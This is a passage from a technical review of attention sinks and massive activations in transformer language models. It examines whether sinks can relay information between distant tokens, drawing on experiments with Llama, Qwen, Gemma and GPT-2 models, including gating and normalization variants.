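| 13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| 13B | Set to their average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero made no difference. Zeroing the massive activations shows that the model depends on them, but the result would have been the same if they had held a vital summary of the text. Replacing them with their average over other texts rules that out, because the model still works even though the average contains nothing about the current text. A number that is the same for every text has zero mutual information with the text, but the model can still need it. The massive activations work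 like the constant $b$ in $y = ax + b$. Setting $b$ to zero makes every answer wrong, and restoring its usual value makes them right again.

The values vary a little. The largest one in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and in the 13B model the variation was only about 1%. The experiment shows that the model does not use this variation, at least for predicting text and answering the questions in those five tasks.

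Sinks could still act as hubs for information about the text in two ways. The intervention didn't change the other 4,094 channels of the sink's vector, which could hold some of that information. The location of a massive activation may also vary with the text, even though its size is constant. In Llama 2 7B, one pair of massive activations appears at the first period, so later tokens could in principle detect where the first sentence ended.

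Sun, Chen and colleagues also split the attention block's output into the part that comes from the sinks and the part that comes from everything else. In Llama 2 7B, the part from the sinks was nearly identical at every position and very similar across texts. They concluded that the model uses the sinks to add a constant to its attention output. To test whether a model would use a constant supplied to it instead of building its own, they gave each head of a small GPT-2 an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. The model reached the same performance and never developed massive activations.

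### From an amplified direction to a fixed key

Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out how a first token turns into a sink in Llama and Qwen models. Their account starts from the first token's attention weight on itself, which is always 1. The output of an attention block at that position is therefore

$$\sum_h W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\, \tilde{x}_1$$

This is the same linear map for every text. In the early layers, it turns the token's vector towards one direction, $s$, almost regardless of the token. When they placed each token in a model's vocabulary at the start of a text, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, only 113 of the 32,000 tokens did not. These were mostly rare characters whose starting vectors had barely changed during training. The same tokens seldom have massive activations at other positions.

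In the early layers, many heads at periods and line breaks put most of their weight on the token itself, whatever comes before it. These tokens are therefore processed almost as if they had no context, so the same linear map turns them towards $s$ as well.

A feed-forward block then amplifies whatever lies along $s$. In these models, the block has the form

$$F(\tilde{x}) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde{x}) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde{x})\big)$$

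where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive. For the tokens that spike, SiLU changes very little. The block is then multiplying two linear functions of the same vector, so its output is quadratic in $\tilde{x}$. In most channels, nothing remarkable follows. In the channels with massive activations, a single direction dominates the quadratic form, and it is nearly the same direction for all of them:

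$$F(\tilde{x})_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde{x})^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the token's vector and $s$, $\lambda_k$ is a large constant for channel $k$, and $d$ appears because normalization gives every vector a length of $\sqrt{d}$. For two random directions, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so a vector unrelated to $s$ produces about $\lambda_k$. A vector that points exactly along $s$ produces $d\lambda_k$, which is 4,096 times as much in Llama 2 7B. Real token vectors aren't random, but the comparison suggests how one block can produce a far larger value for one token than for the others.

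The formula also explains why the affected channels always spike together and in fixed proportions, since they share the factor $(s \cdot \tilde{x})^2$ and differ only in $\lambda_k$. The four values from Llama 2 7B fit this well if each pair belongs to one token, since the ratio of 2,622 to 1,547 is 1.69 and the ratio of 802 to 477 is 1.68.

After that, the values stay in the residual stream because the middle blocks' additions to these channels are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. Of the 64 blocks in Llama 2 7B, the fourth creates the massive activations and the 62nd removes them by adding their negative.

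In between, RMSNorm normalizes the stream before every attention block. Without its learned rescaling, it would turn entries of 2,622 and 1,547 in one token's vector into 55.1 and 32.5, and entries of 802 and 477 in another's into 55.0 and 32.7. The raw values differ by a factor of more than three, but the normalized values are almost the same. An ordinary entry of 0.2 in the first vector would shrink to 0.004, so nearly everything that distinguished the token from others becomes too small to matter much. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the similarity of such tokens' vectors and found that they pointed in different directions before the amplifying block and in nearly the same direction after it.

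The key is a linear function of this normalized vector. Because the vector has only two sizeable entries, the key is roughly a weighted sum of two columns of $W_K$, with weights that hardly change from text to text. Each head's key at the sink is therefore effectively fixed. If training has placed a head's queries closer to that key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, the sink gets most of the weight in that head. Otherwise, the head distributes its attention by content.

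Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. The token still gets high attention scores because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which more than makes up for their length. Larger heads have more room to separate directions, which helps sinks form. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with heads of different sizes, the sink ratio rose from 4% with 8 dimensions per head to 46% with 128.

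### Sinks without spikes

In released models, sinks and massive activations occur at the same tokens, and the mechanism explains why. It does not follow that a model without massive activations would have no sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained it again with other kinds of normalization:

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
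|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich, before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh, which squashes each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich normalization limits what a block can add to the stream, so no single block can insert a value in the thousands. It cut the largest activation to 520, about a seventh of its former size. The sink ratio changed by only about one percentage point, which is negligible given that changing the learning rate alone moved it between 19% and 52%. Since 520 is still large, the two lower rows provide stronger evidence. In one, the largest activation is 92, below the threshold of 100 that Sun, Chen and colleagues set for calling a value massive, and the sinks remain. The DynamicTanh model had the most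 sinks of the four, even though DynamicTanh processes each entry independently and so can't turn a spike into a nearly constant vector.

Attention sinks and massive activations can also move in opposite directions. Without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the largest activation rose to 12,275 and the sink ratio fell to 34%. With twice the training data, the largest activation halved and the sink ratio rose to 63%. Training only on predictions with long contexts produced extremely large activations but few sinks. Adding a learned gate to each attention head suppressed both.

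Gu and colleagues had already found sinks that involve no token. They gave each head an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero, and 73% of heads used it as a sink. The first token was no longer a sink, the massive activations disappeared, and the model predicted as well as before. When they increased the norm of the fixed value, attention moved back to the first token. This hints that attention in these models tends to go to a sink that adds little to the head's output, although a fixed value chosen by the experimenters may work poorly for other reasons.

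Models of standard design therefore usually make sinks through massive activations, but sinks can also form in other ways. Engineers would like to eliminate these activations because extreme values cause trouble when they store a model at low numerical precision, but doing so would not eliminate hubs. A large activation is also not a reliable sign of a hub in a model whose normalization differs from Llama's.

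### Other accounts from 2026

Several groups published explanations of these phenomena in 2026, and their claims overlap despite their different terms. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace massive activations to one layer in each model and find that sinks appear in the next layer. In the language model Qwen3-4B, the massive activations arise at layer 7, and *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found the same timing. But Shi and colleagues attribute the massive activations partly to RMSNorm. At layer 7, the first token's normalized vector is much longer than those of other tokens, and only RMSNorm's learned rescaling can cause that.

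Much of this disagreement is about where to count the rescaling. Rescaling a vector and then multiplying it by a matrix is the same as multiplying it by a different matrix, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues count the rescaling as part of the feed-forward weights. The disagreement over the claim about a single layer is real, because they found two blocks that raise the values in Qwen2.5 7B, in layers 4 and 5.

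Shi and colleagues also tried to loosen the fixed direction. From the critical layer onwards, they masked the channels of the attention block's input that had large rescaling factors. This weakened the sinks without removing them and slightly raised Qwen3-4B's scores, for example from 53.8 to 54.3 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. This small gain suggests that a standard model can work with somewhat weaker sinks than it has.

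Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that, in each model, a single fixed channel in the input to the amplifying block controls whether a token develops massive activations. Once the channel's value is large enough (or small enough, depending on the model), the output becomes approximately quadratic, as in the account above. The two descriptions agree if $s$ lies almost entirely along that channel. Only one sign should work. Squaring gives the same result for positive and negative inputs, but SiLU sends large negative numbers to nearly zero, so a vector pointing away from $s$ isn't amplified.

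The step from self-attention to sink has the most direct experimental support. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026; RoPE stands for rotary encodings) forced a token in the middle of a text to attend only to itself in every layer. The sink score at that position rose in all five models tested, whether the token was the 8th, 16th or 32nd. The effect was weak in one model, where the score at position 32 rose from 0 to only 0.09. In the other four, the scores rose to between 0.47 and 0.85 at the 8th and 32nd positions. Isolation from the context is enough to turn an arbitrary token into a sink in most of these models, so the first position is special only because the causal mask isolates it.

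GPT-2 is the exception. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied its smallest version, which differs from Llama in two relevant ways. It adds a learned positional vector to each token, and it adds a learned constant $b_Q$ to each query. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ then contains the term

$$b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$$

which doesn't depend on $i$ at all, so it makes $j$ equally attractive to every position. The first feed-forward block turns the positional vector of the first position into a few very large values, in exactly the channels where this term is most sensitive.

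Ran-Milo and colleagues measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of a 40-token text to the first token. It was normally 0.56, but fell to 0.25 when they removed the query constants and to 0.02 when they replaced the first token's positional vector with the second's. Zeroing the three columns of the key matrix for the channels with the largest values lowered it to 0.37, while zeroing three random columns had no effect. The weight stayed at 0.56 when they erased the first token's content and left only its positional vector.

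No part of this circuit is necessary for sinks in general. Many models have no query constants. Gu and colleagues found sinks in a model without any positional encoding, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found them in 74% of the heads of a model without feed-forward blocks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that there is no universal mechanism, and that a fix for sinks in one architecture may fail in another. Training seems to use whatever mechanism the architecture offers to produce a position whose key attracts attention in most heads and barely depends on the text.

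## Whether a sink in a causal language model can link distant tokens

To link two distant tokens, a hub has to take in information from one and send it to the other. Premise 3 of the argument requires links in both directions, and premise 4 requires what the hub sends to depend on the text. The first token, the usual sink in a language model, meets neither requirement in any useful way, because the causal mask prevents it from taking in information from later tokens.

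### Links out and none in

Write $x_1^{(\ell)}$ for the first token's vector after $\ell$ layers. Since the first token attends only to itself, and attention is the only step that mixes positions, each layer applies some function $f_\ell$ to this one vector:

$$x_1^{(\ell)} = f_\ell\big(x_1^{(\ell-1)}\big) = f_\ell\big(f_{\ell-1}(\cdots f_1(x_1^{(0)}))\big)$$

No other token appears in the formula, so replacing the rest of the text leaves the first token's vector unchanged at every layer, whatever the model's weights.

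The two-step route from $j$ to $i$ through the first token has the factor $A^{(2)}_{i1}A^{(1)}_{1j}$. The second weight is exactly zero for every $j$ after the first position, so the route carries nothing even if $i$ gives the sink a weight of 0.99. Longer routes through the first token fail too, because causal attention never carries information to an earlier position, so a path from $j$ to $i$ can pass only through positions between them.

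In a text of $n$ tokens, position $k$ can relay information only from a token before it to a token after it, so it can link $(k-1)(n-k)$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. With 1,000 tokens, position 500 could link half of all pairs, position 10 could link 1.8%, and position 1 could link none.

A position that only sends information can still make two others dependent. Tokens 100 and 900 both receive the first token's value, so their vectors may both reflect what the first token was. They can share nothing else through it. The first token carries at most 15 bits if the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and zero in the many models that start every text with the same beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token.

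The weight that position $i$ gives to the sink does vary with the text. If an earlier token's key closely matches $i$'s query, the sink's weight falls and $i$ receives less of the sink's value. But that key enters $i$'s softmax directly, so this information doesn't travel through the sink either.

### A text of 1,000 tokens

Under full attention, a token can attend to any earlier token in one layer, so it is hard to see what a hub would add. Suppose instead that each of 1,000 tokens can attend only to itself and the 10 tokens before it. Information from position 100 then moves at most 10 places per layer and needs at least 80 layers to reach position 900. Now suppose every token can also attend to the first token.

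| Permitted attention | Layers from position 100 to 900 | Layers from position 1 to 900 |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 previous tokens | 80 | 90 |
| The 10 previous tokens and a first-token sink | 80 | 1 |
| The 10 previous tokens and a first token that also attends to every token | 2 | 1 |

The sink shortens only the paths from the first token to the 989 tokens more than 10 places after it, about 0.2% of all pairs. Paths between all other pairs stay the same length, so a 32-layer model would still carry information from position 100 no farther than position 420. Lee uses the term "under-reaching" for this kind of failure in graph neural networks, where a model has too few layers for information to get from one node to another.

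The argument depends on the hub in the last row. The causal mask rules it out, because that hub would let position 100 use information from position 101, the token the model is supposed to predict at position 100.

Gladia Research Group's *Attention sinks from the graph perspective*, a blog post, appears to contradict this. It argues that repeated causal attention makes information accumulate in the first tokens. The post treats the attention weights as a matrix $A$ and takes its powers to imitate a stack of layers. With three tokens that spread their attention evenly,

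$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.33 & 0.33 & 0.33 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0.61 & 0.28 & 0.11 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column, which shows how much of each token's mixture comes from the first token, does grow as the post describes. After two layers, the first token supplies 61% of the third token's mixture, up from 33%. But the first row, which shows what the first token receives, is still (1, 0, 0), so nothing from the other tokens accumulates in it. Part of the confusion comes from the word "sink", which describes where attention goes, even though the first token is a source of information for the later tokens.

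### Letting the first token read

In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let the first token, BOS, attend to the entire prompt in models that were already trained. While the model processed the prompt, they removed the causal mask from BOS's row at a single layer and kept it for all other tokens. This doesn't reveal the answer, because the model hasn't generated it yet.

They first compared the BOS vector across 500 prompts with images. In the unmodified models it hardly varied, as the derivation predicts. They then matched each modified BOS vector to the prompt whose other tokens had the most similar average vector. This picked the correct prompt in up to 68% of cases in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and up to 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, two vision-language models, compared with 0.2% by chance. The BOS position can evidently hold plenty of information about the input once it has access to the input.

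The models also answered somewhat more accurately. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on four text benchmarks rose from 56.2% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 60.9%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's average on four image benchmarks rose from 77.3% to 78.6%. Zhu and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the data, which they excluded from the final scores. Full attention already linked every answer token to the whole prompt, so the gain can't come from giving answer tokens access to distant ones. It might come from a ready-made summary being easier to use than hundreds of separate tokens.

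The summary may not be the only cause, since the change also made BOS less of a sink, cutting its share of attention by 2 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Much of that attention went to tokens in the prompt instead. Zhu and colleagues note that their measurements don't separate the two effects.

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) had found a very different result in a similar experiment, reported in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, with models that take video, audio and text together. They lifted the causal mask for sink tokens from the layer where sinks first appear to the second-to-last layer. The heads' outputs at those tokens stayed almost the same, with slight differences in the last layer. Accuracy rose by 0.09 to 0.25 percentage points in four comparisons.

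The difference may depend on whether a token can attend to the prompt before it develops massive activations. Once a sink has them, normalization makes its vector nearly constant, and anything attention then adds is tiny by comparison. A token that attends to the prompt earlier may never turn towards the direction that triggers the activations. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the accuracy figures don't support it especially well, because Zhu and colleagues found that performance hardly depended on which layer they opened.

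### Delimiters in mid-text

A sink at a period or line break in the middle of a text has tokens on both sides, so the causal mask allows it to relay information from earlier tokens to later ones. Such delimiters are the best candidates for relays in ordinary text.

For delimiters with massive activations, the trouble is premise 4. The activations in Llama 2 7B allow a rough estimate of how much a delimiter could pass on. Suppose its two extreme entries are 802 and 477, and its other 4,094 entries have the typical size of 0.2. The extreme entries give the vector a length of about 933, while the rest on their own have a length of about 13. After normalization, the ordinary content is therefore about a 73rd of its usual size. An attention weight of 0.9 on this delimiter delivers as much of that content as a weight of 0.012 on an ordinary token. With the model's larger pair of activations, the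 figure is 0.004. (A head's value matrix could partly make up for this by amplifying the other channels, so these are estimates and not limits.)

A delimiter might still get round this problem, because its ordinary content stays in the residual stream at its original size and only normalization makes it small. It could take in the preceding text before its massive activations appear, and later tokens could read it after those activations disappear. Sun, Canziani and colleagues give block numbers for several models, which show how few attention blocks fall in these two periods. In Llama 2 7B, two attention blocks come before the activations appear and one comes after they disappear. Llama 3 8B also has two before, but none after, because the last block removes them. Qwen3 8B has seven before, which leaves more room for a delimiter to take in text in one block and be read by later tokens in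 another.

Even in those early layers, a delimiter that will develop massive activations tends to attend mostly to itself. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace this to its starting vector, which points in almost the same direction as the learned rescaling in RMSNorm. The rescaling makes the normalized vector unusually long, and many heads then give it most of the weight. The delimiter therefore takes in little of the preceding text in the layers where it would have the best chance of passing it on.

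The location of the activations varies with the text, so it can also carry information. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the location of one delimiter can carry at most 10 bits, which is less than it takes to specify a single token.

Not every delimiter has massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, periods after the first one have none, so they can collect information about their sentences and pass it on. But they lack a fixed key that would attract attention in most heads. Such a delimiter may act as a relay for the heads that attend to it, but there is no reason to expect it to be a hub for the whole text. In these models, the nearly constant vector that makes a token a strong sink also means that the token carries little information about the text. This trade-off is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' experiment, in which BOS lost attention when it began to carry content.

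### Summary tokens and images

A designer can deliberately build a relay into a model. *Efficient Vision-Language Models by Summarizing Visual Tokens into Compact Registers* (2024) adds a few learned tokens to a language model that receives an image as a long series of tokens. In the third layer, the added tokens attend strongly to the image tokens, which the model then removes to save computation. Later layers can get information about the image only from the added tokens or from text tokens that had already attended to it. In an attention map for one photograph, the added tokens focused on a rock in the water and a boat's mast. The added tokens can attend to the image under a causal mask because they come after it, and they don't need a massive activation that makes them constant.

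Some researchers working on vision-language models go further and claim that the first token itself summarizes the image. In *Let ViT Speak*, Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a single transformer on images followed by their captions and found that attention concentrated on the first token. They explain this by proposing that some image tokens collect information from all the patches and come to summarize the whole image, so text tokens can get most of what they need from these few.

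The mask makes this possible. In their model, image tokens attend to one another in both directions, and only the text is causal. The first token is therefore a patch that can attend to the other 195 patches of a 224-pixel image, so the derivation above doesn't apply to it. That patch also comes before all the text, so every caption token can attend to it. Training encourages the summary because the model is trained only to predict the caption, and Fang and colleagues describe the summary as a shortcut for doing so. With a fully causal mask, the first patch could not have contained information about the other patches, whatever the input order or training.

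Concentrated attention alone doesn't show that the first patch contains a summary, because an image token that contributed the same vector for every image could attract just as much attention. The identification test that Zhu and colleagues applied to BOS would distinguish the two cases.

In the more common design, a separate vision transformer processes the image first and passes its output to a causal language model, so every image token may contain information from the whole image before the causal mask applies. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) examines sinks that originate in the vision transformer. It reports that they receive attention from patches spread across the foreground or the background, whereas other tokens receive it mainly from their neighbours. This shows that the sinks can send information widely, but not that they have collected any.

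*See What You Are Told* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, finding that visual sinks are unrelated to the main subject of the image. Their extreme values occur in the same channels as in the underlying language model, so the model probably produces them the same way it produces sinks in text. The two findings may concern different tokens. Yoo and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that sinks inherited from the vision transformer capture coarse information about the whole scene, unlike sinks that arise in the language model.

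A claim that "visual sinks" carry image content could be true under one definition of a sink and false under a stricter one. One criterion counts a token as a visual sink if its value in certain channels is at least 20 times the root mean square of its vector. When Yoo and colleagues applied this criterion to Qwen2.5-Omni, most tokens in the deeper layers qualified. For the question "Is the helicopter visible?", these included tokens that showed the helicopter. Usually only one token per layer met the stricter threshold for massive activations in language models.

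### Replacing the sink

If sinks relayed information that the model needed, a substitute that can't relay anything should make the model worse. Gated attention is such a substitute. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the version that several later experiments use. It calculates a gate from the vector at position $i$ and multiplies the attention output there by it:

$$g_i = \sigma(W_g \tilde{x}_i + b_g), \qquad \tilde{o}_i = g_i \odot o_i$$

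The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. When a head has nothing useful to add at position $i$, the gate can multiply its output by nearly zero, so a sink is no longer needed to absorb the head's attention weight. The gate uses only the vector already at $i$, so it brings in no information from other positions.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with several kinds of gate:

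| Gate | Sink ratio | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| One per channel, from the current vector | 4.5% | 10.0 | 202 |
| One per head, from the current vector | 6.4% | 10.1 | 186 |
| One per token, from the current vector | 31.2% | 10.2 | 316 |
| One per channel, the same for every input | 42.2% | 10.1 | 1,922 |
| From the position alone | 41.1% | 10.1 | 1,755 |
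| From the token's starting vector alone | 31.1% | 10.0 | 1,966 |

Sinks nearly vanished only when the gate could respond to the current vector and differ between heads. This suggests that sinks in these models mainly turn down individual heads when they aren't needed. The model with a sink ratio of 4.5% predicted text as well as the original did, which counts against the Gladia post's conclusion that a causal transformer without sinks must have a fault in how it passes information and will perform worse.

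Fang and colleagues added the same kind of gate to their image model. Image and text tokens then attended less to the first token, text tokens attended more to the image in the deeper layers, and training became more stable. The model should have performed worse if the first patch had been an indispensable summary of the image.

Another approach changes the softmax. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, describe a 2023 proposal by Evan Miller to add a constant $c$ to its denominator:

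$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{c + \sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Suppose three tokens each have a score of −3. The ordinary softmax gives each of them a weight of one-third. With $c = 1$ added to the denominator, each gets 0.043, and no token receives the remaining 87% of the weight. The constant has the same effect as an extra key with a score of $\ln c$ and a value of zero. If each head learns its own $c$, the constant becomes a learned sink term, which belongs to no token and so can't link two tokens. Gu and colleagues tested a similar design, with an extra learned key and a zero value, and their model predicted text as well as before.

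These results are strong evidence that a model can do without sinks, but the models were trained with the substitute from the start. They might have learned to send directly what another model sends through a delimiter, since full attention links every pair of tokens the mask permits. Equal perplexity therefore shows that relaying through delimiter sinks is unnecessary, but not whether an ordinary trained model does it. This limitation hardly matters for the first token, because the mask already prevents it from relaying information.

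Removing heads from a finished model avoids that problem. Sok and colleagues deleted one head at a time from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. Deleting a head that gave most of its attention to BOS made almost no difference to MMLU scores. Deleting many of these heads together did more harm. At a pruning ratio of 25%, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, and its perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55. Another pruning method, which didn't select heads by their sinks, raised perplexity only to 10.75 at the same ratio but lowered accuracy further, to 57.2%.

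In Qwen2.5-Omni, Yoo and colleagues found no consistent effect even from deleting single heads. Two heads gave about three-quarters of their attention to the sink. Deleting one raised the score on a test of audio and video hallucinations by 1.4%, and deleting the other lowered it by 3.9%. They take this as a sign that sinks carry functional information. But each head also gave about a quarter of its attention to other tokens, and deleting the head removed that contribution too.

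Yoo and colleagues also set the largest entry of each sink's key to zero, which removed most of the attention to the sink. Accuracy on one video benchmark fell from 54.1% to 48.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 51.7% to 37.8% in a second model. The keys matter to these models, but a key that held back unwanted attention would matter just as much even if it were the same for every input, as the experiments with massive activations showed.

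None of these interventions isolates relaying, in which a sink attends to earlier tokens and later tokens then attend to the sink. Deleting a head or changing a sink's key mainly affects the second step. A direct test would block a delimiter from attending to anything before it, while letting later tokens attend to both the delimiter and the earlier text. If predictions hundreds of tokens later stayed the same, the delimiter would not have been relaying anything they needed. If they got worse, substituting the delimiter's vector from another text could test whether the model needed information specific to the original text or only a typical delimiter vector.

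## How sinks affect the range of mixing in language models

Several papers on language models propose that a sink that adds almost nothing of its own makes tokens depend on each other less, because it leaves less attention for the rest of the text. If 80% of a token's attention goes to the sink, for example, only 20% is left for other tokens. Premise 5 would then fail for these sinks, because the argument assumes that hubs make distant tokens depend on each other more.

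### Over-mixing

An attention head outputs a weighted average, and repeated averaging makes vectors more similar. After enough layers, the vectors at different positions may become so similar that the model can no longer tell the tokens apart. Researchers call this over-mixing or over-smoothing. The second term comes from work on graph neural networks.

Suppose each layer moves every token's vector 10% of the way towards the average of all of them. The differences between tokens then shrink by 10% at each layer, and only 3% remains after 32 layers. If every token instead gives 90% of its attention to a sink with a value of zero, each layer moves the vectors only 1% of the way, and 72% remains.

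Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that models learn sinks because sinks keep over-mixing in check. They distinguish two kinds of collapse. In rank collapse, the final vectors of all tokens lie close to their average $\bar{x}^{(L)}$:

$$\Big(\sum_i \big\|x_i^{(L)} - \bar{x}^{(L)}\big\|^2\Big)^{1/2} < \Delta$$

Representational collapse concerns only the last two positions. When a text ends with the same token twice, the distance between the final vectors of those two tokens falls below $\Delta$ as the text before them grows. Rank collapse implies representational collapse, but the converse doesn't hold, because two tokens' vectors can become nearly identical while the others remain distinct. In a transformer without residual connections or nonlinear steps, rank collapse happens exponentially fast with depth. Real transformers have both,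 so rank collapse is only a tendency in them.

Longer texts also increase mixing, because attention scores have a limited range. If one token's score is 10 higher than all the others, it gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 2% among a million. A sink's score is limited in the same way, so a sink that takes most of the attention in a short text may take much less in a very long one.

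### A bound on how far a change spreads

To measure mixing, Barbero and colleagues ask how much the final vector at position $i$ changes when the starting vector at position $j$ changes slightly. They prove an upper limit:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_i^{(L)}}{\partial x_j^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{j \to k_1 \to \cdots \to i} \bar{A}^{(1)}_{k_1 j}\,\bar{A}^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1} \cdots \bar{A}^{(L)}_{i\,k_{L-1}}$$

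The sum runs over every route from $j$ to $i$ through the $L$ layers. Each $\bar{A}$ adds up the attention weights of all heads in a layer, plus a term for the residual stream where a position links to itself. The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. More layers, heads and tokens add to the sum, so Barbero and colleagues predict stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

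The formula also implies that sinks weaken indirect routes the most. If every token gives the first token 80% of its attention in every head, 20% is left for each step between ordinary tokens. A route with one such step keeps a fifth of its strength, and a route with three keeps less than a hundredth. The first token can't make up the loss by relaying information between other tokens.

This is only a loose upper limit. With $C = 2$, it multiplies the sum by about 4 billion for a 32-layer model. The proof also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out cases where a token's key scores higher than the sink's and activates a head.

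For the question of range, the more important point is that positional distance appears nowhere in the formula. Within one head, the weights that position $i$ gives to a near token $j$ and a far token $m$ have the ratio

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{im}} = e^{\,s_{ij} - s_{im}}$$

which doesn't involve the sink. Adding a sink scales down both weights by the same factor. A sink can therefore shorten a model's range only if it takes more attention in some heads, or at some positions, than in others.

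### Removing the sink from Gemma 7B

To test the idea on Google's Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a paragraph about Shakespeare, from "greatest" to "best", and compared the model's internal vectors for the two versions. When they left out the BOS token, the change spread much further, and attention maps from four heads became smoother, with the weight distributed over many tokens.

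They then asked the model to add up longer and longer lists of numbers. At the last layer, the tokens' vectors lay farther from their average with BOS than without it, and this gap grew as the lists got longer. Both results fit the over-mixing account.

However, removing BOS may do more than remove a sink. Barbero and colleagues also trained 120-million-parameter models with BOS always first. When they left it out after training, the sink ratio fell from 91% to 0.05% and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, or from about 15 to about 1,900 in perplexity. If Gemma also learned to depend on BOS in this way, the tests compared a working model with a broken one, and the vectors could differ for many reasons besides the missing sink. The word-change test also used only one paragraph and one word.

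Models trained without a fixed BOS used whichever token came first as the sink. Their sink ratio was 65% with or without BOS, and the loss hardly changed. Comparing models trained with and without sinks would avoid the problem, but the usual way to train a model without sinks is to add gates, which can also limit mixing.

### Larger models have more sinks

The prediction about size held in Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Barbero and colleagues used 170 texts of 64 tokens and a strict threshold, counting a head only if the first token received more than 80% of its attention on average. The last column follows from their percentages:

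| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink | Remaining heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% | 553 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% | 1,357 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% | 3,501 |

The 80% figure for the largest model is rounded. That model has a much higher share of strong sinks than the smallest model, but also more than six times as many heads without one. The models differ in depth, width and number of heads, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

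More sinks don't seem to mean a shorter range, either. Maiorca and colleagues measured gradients and found that dependence fell more slowly with distance in larger models. If sinks were the main influence on range, it should have fallen faster, because Barbero and colleagues found more sinks in larger models, though the two groups measured different things.

### Training on short and long contexts

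To test the prediction about context length, Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks. Sinks became much more common as the texts got longer, then levelled off. All the models predicted text about equally well.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found almost no such effect in their 7-billion-parameter model, which had a sink ratio of 42.1% even when it trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. It also trained on 20 times as much data as the small models. More training raised the ratio in their other experiments, so the small models trained on short texts might have developed sinks with more data.

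Sun, Canziani and colleagues also varied the shortest context. The model still read each text from the beginning, but they counted its prediction errors only within a chosen range of positions:

| Positions that count towards the training loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
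| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The sink ratio fell sharply when the early positions were excluded. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly support short-range prediction. Every position can attend to the first token, so a head can send its attention there and ignore distant text when that text doesn't help.

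Having fewer predictions to learn from can't explain the drop. The runs on positions 1,024 to 5,120 and 2,048 to 6,144 had about as many predictions per text as the run on positions 1 to 4,096. Their perplexity was no worse, but their sink ratios were 8.0% and 5.8%.

The way sinks were measured is a more serious concern. Every sink ratio is reported for texts of 64 tokens. In the late-loss runs, the model was never trained to predict anything at those positions, so they affected the loss only through the keys and values that later tokens used. The same heads might still have relied on a sink at position 3,000. In three of the four late-loss runs, the largest activation was also eight to eleven times its usual size, which would be odd if the model no longer used a fixed key (although these activations can exist without sinks). Measuring the ratio beyond position 1,024 would show whether the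 heads still relied on a sink there.

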